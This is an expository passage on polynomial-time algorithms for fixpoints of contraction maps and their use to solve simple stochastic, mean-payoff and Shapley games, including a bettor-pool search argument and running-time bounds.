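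OpenAI's algorithms use the structure of the games, in particular that the Bellman operator is monotone. Soleymani and Farina's method needs neither monotonicity nor a description of the game. It also works for systems that contain an equation such as $x_2=1-x_3$, as long as the map never increases distances.

### Polynomial time

An algorithm that uses only the operator's monotonicity, and can access the operator only by evaluating it, cannot run in polynomial time. Soleymani and Farina report that Chen, Gao and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding a fixpoint of a monotone map on a $d$-dimensional grid with $N$ points along each side can require $(\log N)^{\Omega(\log d)}$ evaluations, where $\Omega(\log d)$ means at least a constant times $\log d$. This holds even for randomised algorithms and for maps with a single fixpoint. When $N$ has polynomially many digits, this lower bound is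 quasipolynomial.

For maps that never increase distances, however, Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed in 2024 that $O(d^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ evaluations are enough, and later lowered this to $O(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$. Choosing where to evaluate next still took exponential time, so a polynomial-time algorithm needed a faster way to choose its points.

The method for doing so came from work on linear programming. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial algorithms, beginning with the ellipsoid method, perform more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more digits. Lu and colleagues adapted part of OpenAI's construction to prove a lemma that an approximate fixpoint of any contraction can be found in time polynomial in $d$,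 $\log(1/\gamma)$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The search again uses the fact that the coordinate farthest from the fixpoint moves in the right direction. It keeps a large pool of imaginary bettors, each with a guess about the fixpoint's position in up to four coordinates. Before each probe, the algorithm chooses a point where the bettors as a group cannot profit, whichever directions the coordinates move in. It also runs smaller searches of the same kind and takes the median of their answers in each coordinate. The pool's total wealth never grows. If the search kept missing the fixpoint, the bettors with correct guesses would eventually own more than the whole pool, which is impossible, so the search must succeed.

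This is polynomial because every search below the top level starts the same number of smaller searches, 524,289, and the depth is proportional to $\log d$. A constant raised to a multiple of $\log d$ is a power of $d$. In Soleymani and Farina's algorithm, the corresponding factor grows with $d$ and the required precision, which puts a second logarithm in the exponent.

The lemma settles Condon's question. A simple stochastic game reduces to finding the fixpoint of a discounted game, where the discount and the required precision have polynomially many digits. The algorithm finds that fixpoint in polynomial time, rounding gives the exact values, and the values give optimal policies. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out in October that a polynomial algorithm for contractions would imply this. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum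 stochastic games with perfect information among the results of that November.

By the reductions, stochastic parity games and stochastic mean-payoff games also have polynomial-time algorithms. So do two tasks that Dorfman and Zwick had shown the month before to be equally hard: solving a mean-payoff game from scratch and finding optimal policies when its values are known.

In its current form, the algorithm is far too slow to run. The number of probes grows roughly as $d^{60}$. The algorithm would make more than $10^{40}$ probes on the two-state game, which value iteration solves in two rounds.

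Lu and colleagues instead use the lemma to solve mean-payoff games in strongly polynomial time when the number $k$ of random vertices is fixed. When there are no random vertices, their algorithm keeps one policy for each player and computes what each guarantees. It then solves a fixpoint problem centred halfway between the two guarantees and uses the answer to improve both policies, which at least halves the largest distance between the guarantees. The possible distances fall into polynomially many ranges, whatever the size of the payments, so the distance reaches 0 after polynomially many rounds.

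The algorithm restores the random vertices one at a time. It replaces a random vertex with an ending that has an unknown payment $x$ and solves the simpler game with $x$ left as a symbol. Whenever it has to compare two quantities that depend on $x$, it solves the simpler game again with a trial number in place of $x$. The result decides the comparison by showing whether the true payment is above or below the trial number. A run of $T$ steps may contain up to $T$ comparisons, and each may take another $T$ steps, so every random vertex roughly squares the running time. A game of size $N$ with $k$ random vertices therefore takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations. This is polynomial for each fixed $k$ but impractical for games with many random vertices. For those games, the number of operations in the general polynomial algorithm still depends on the number of digits in the input.

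The fixpoint lemma also holds for Shapley's games, where the players move simultaneously. Applying the operator once then means solving a small matrix game at every state with a linear program. If every move has some chance of ending play, the operator is a contraction, so a computer can approximate the values to any number of digits in polynomial time. Rounding to an exact fraction no longer always works, because a value can be irrational, like the $2-\sqrt2$ in the snowball game with nightfall.
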